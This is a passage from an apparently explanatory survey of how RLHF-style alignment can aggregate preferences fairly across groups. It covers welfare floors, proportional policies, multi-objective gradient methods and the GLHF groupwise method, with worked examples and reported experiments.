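where $R_{\mathrm{pop}}$ is the target population's expected reward and $u$ is the protected group. The solution has the familiar form

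$$\pi_\lambda(y\mid x)\;\propto\;\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,\exp\!\Big(\frac{r_{\mathrm{pop}}(x,y)+\lambda\,r_u(x,y)}{\beta}\Big).$$

This objective is therefore also a weighted sum, with weights determined by the problem. If the policy meets the floor without extra weight on the protected group, $\lambda$ is zero. Otherwise the algorithm increases $\lambda$ until the group's expected reward reaches $c$. With one protected group, the algorithm only has to search over $\lambda$, a single number.

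The multiplier $\lambda$ is also the rate at which the population average falls as the floor rises. In the example without a KL penalty, each unit of reward guaranteed to the minority lowers the average by 0.44 as long as the policy mixes A and C. Above a floor of 0.5, the policy has to mix in B and the rate rises to 0.76. A developer can look at these rates before choosing a floor, whereas the max-min objective raises the lowest group's reward however much the average falls. The two approaches give the same result at the highest floor that both groups can have at once, which is 0.545, the max-min value.

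A floor gives a group absolute priority while its reward is below the floor and none once the floor is met. If both values meet the floor, the constraint treats a minority reward of 0.4 the same as 0.5. Whoever sets the floor therefore has to justify its exact level, and that level needs a zero point that comparisons do not supply. Latham and Moharrami make this explicit and mention an alternative that avoids the problem, which is to require a minimum gain over the reference policy. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, requiring the minority to be no worse off than under that policy means a floor of 0.5, and the trained policy always gives C. If the reference policy almost always gives A, the same requirement gives the minority almost no protection.

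The learned reward may overstate how well the protected group is doing, so Latham and Moharrami offer a cautious version that raises the floor by the largest plausible error. If their assumptions hold, the resulting policy meets the original floor with high probability. If the data are too weak to certify any policy, the algorithm stops and reports this. The method assumes, among other things, that rewards are linear and that the protected group labels every comparison the general population labels, though a small group rarely supplies that much data. The guarantee covers only the average over prompts, not each prompt.

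Their test on language data used PKU-SafeRLHF and did not involve a protected group. The dataset has about 74,000 training comparisons in which annotators marked the safer and the more helpful of two responses. The objective was safety, with a floor on helpfulness set at 70% of the possible improvement over the reference policy. The policy only had to choose between the two responses in the dataset. It missed the floor by 0.0006 on the training data but met it on new data, while the safety score rose from −1.90 to −1.60. The algorithm can meet a floor as measured by its own reward model, but the test doesn't show whether people would be better off.

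*Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment* (2026) reports a simulation in which standard RLHF, a strategyproof rule and maximizing average welfare all left some people with negative welfare. Adding a welfare floor for everyone removed these cases but somewhat lowered the average.

### Proportional policies

Another idea is to divide the responses between groups with different favourites in proportion to their share of the population. *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, a 2026 paper by Kihyun Kim, Jiawei Zhang and colleagues, looks for a shared policy that does this. According to Brodkey and colleagues, the policy also limits what anyone can gain by misreporting.

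In the example, exact proportionality means giving A 80% of the time and B 20%. This keeps the minority's favourite, which nearly disappears when RLHF trains on a pooled reward with a weak KL penalty. But proportionality among favourites leaves out good compromises such as C. Giving A and C half the time each gives the majority the same 0.80 and the minority 0.25 instead of 0.20. This mixture maximizes population-weighted Nash welfare. Without C, maximizing Nash welfare would also give A 80% of the time and B 20%, so it amounts to a proportional rule that uses compromises when they are available.

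The proportional policy needs only each group's size and favourite response, not rewards on a common scale. However, group size now matters, so a group can gain by appearing larger than it is.

### Updates that improve every objective

Some methods for training on several objectives look at conflicts between gradients instead of comparing rewards. A gradient is the direction in which a small change to the model's parameters improves an objective fastest. Two methods from 2026, MGDA-Decoupled and RACO, belong to this line of work, which seeks updates that are good for every objective at once. The classic version, the multiple-gradient descent algorithm (MGDA), takes the objectives' gradients $g_1,\dots,g_K$ and chooses the weights that make the combined gradient as short as possible:

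$$\min_{w\in\Delta}\;\Big\|\sum_k w_k\,g_k\Big\|^2.$$

A small step in the combined direction improves every objective unless that direction is zero. In that case, no small step can improve them all, and training stops.

The formula resembles the one for worst-case weights, but it maximizes the smallest rate of improvement rather than the smallest reward. Training can therefore stop at any policy where no objective can improve without making another worse, and many such policies are very unequal. In the three-response example, always giving A is one of them, since any gain for the minority would lower the majority's reward.

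The starting point determines which of these policies training reaches. If the reference policy gives each response a third of the time, the rewards start at 0.533 for the majority and 0.5 for the minority. If every step then improves both, training ends at C or a mixture of C with a little B, close to the max-min solution. If the reference policy always gives A, training does not change it. These methods suit a developer who wants more helpfulness without losing any safety, but they offer little to a group that the reference policy already serves badly.

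### Holding each group to its own best

All the rules so far give everyone the same policy and divide the resulting losses among the groups. If the model has information about its users, such as from their account settings, it can answer them differently and avoid some of these losses. In the three-response example, giving A to the majority and B to the minority is worth 1 to each group. GR-DPO already puts the group's name in the prompt, but it trains on the largest loss. Brodkey and colleagues' Groupwise Learning from Human Feedback (GLHF) compares each group's result with the best result that one fixed policy could achieve for that group alone.

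This is easy when groups do not overlap, because a developer can train a separate policy for each. But a user who is over 45, a parent and a beginner belongs to three groups and can receive only one answer. Training a policy for each combination of groups would make the groups separate again, but ten groups can form up to 1,024 combinations, most of them with very little data.

GLHF instead keeps one small policy per group, which Brodkey and colleagues call a specialist, and learns from one comparison per user:

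1. When a user arrives, mix the specialists of all the groups the user belongs to. This mixture is the current policy for that user.
2. Draw one response from the mixture and another at random from the rest, and ask the user which is better.
3. Update the specialists of all the user's groups, and the weights they have in the mixture.

The final policy averages the mixtures from all rounds. Drawing the first response from the current policy focuses the questions on responses users are likely to receive.

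GLHF guarantees that, within every group, no fixed policy beats the learned policy in comparisons by more than a small margin, measured as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing. Such a policy always exists, because each combination of group memberships could be given its own unbeatable policy. GLHF finds one without learning each combination separately. With $m$ responses, $K$ groups and $T$ comparisons, the bound on this margin for a group with population share $p_k$ scales roughly as $\sqrt{(m-1)\log K/(T p_k)}$. The bound therefore grows slowly as groups are added, but it is about ten times as large for a group of 1% as for the whole population.

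If all users' choices are equally noisy, the comparison guarantee also bounds each group's distortion relative to its own best fixed policy, and this bound approaches the one Gölz and colleagues proved for a whole population. When a group's members share the same favourite response and the KL limit allows the policy to always give it, the group's distortion approaches 1.

GLHF requires the policy to meet a separate standard for every group at once, without identifying which group is worst off. This protects more people than minimizing the largest loss, as GR-DPO does. Under GR-DPO, reducing the loss of a group that is already below the maximum does not improve the objective, even if a much better policy exists for that group.

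Good results for overlapping groups do not ensure a good result for the whole population. Brodkey and colleagues give an example with three equally common kinds of user. One group contains the first and second kinds, and another contains the second and third. If the policy serves only the second kind well, each group gets half of its best welfare, but the population gets a third of its best. Adding a group that contains everyone solves this.

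Brodkey and colleagues tested GLHF on human preferences using 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees. The six groups were everyone, people over 45, women, people with little coffee expertise, parents, and people who work from home. They simulated one comparison per person for training and measured welfare with other people's ratings. In the second study, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", producing 1,497 artificial respondents. The table shows the distortion of the worst-served group, averaged over many runs.

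| Policy | Coffee ratings | Synthetic ratings |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF with everyone in one group | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning, one policy for everyone | 1.28 | 1.36 |
| Untrained, all responses equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

For coffee, training one shared policy left the worst-served group worse off than not training. The shared policies moved towards what most people liked, which differed from what older, female and less expert drinkers liked. The more freedom the shared policies had to depart from equal probabilities, the worse the worst-served group did, while GLHF improved. The population as a whole lost nothing under GLHF, with a distortion of 0.99 compared with 1.01 for Nash learning. Distortion can fall below 1 because GLHF gives different people different responses. Equal probabilities did badly in the synthetic study partly because two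 of the six answers were wrong.

Choosing among four coffees or six fixed answers is far easier than writing text. GLHF stores a probability for every possible response. A language model can produce too many responses for this, so a practical version would need a different algorithm or a short list of candidates. Brodkey and colleagues also chose some of the groups because their tastes differed from the average, which favours a method that uses group membership. None of the baselines used group membership, so the studies show that knowing the groups helps, but not that GLHF uses this knowledge better than GR-DPO or separate training would.
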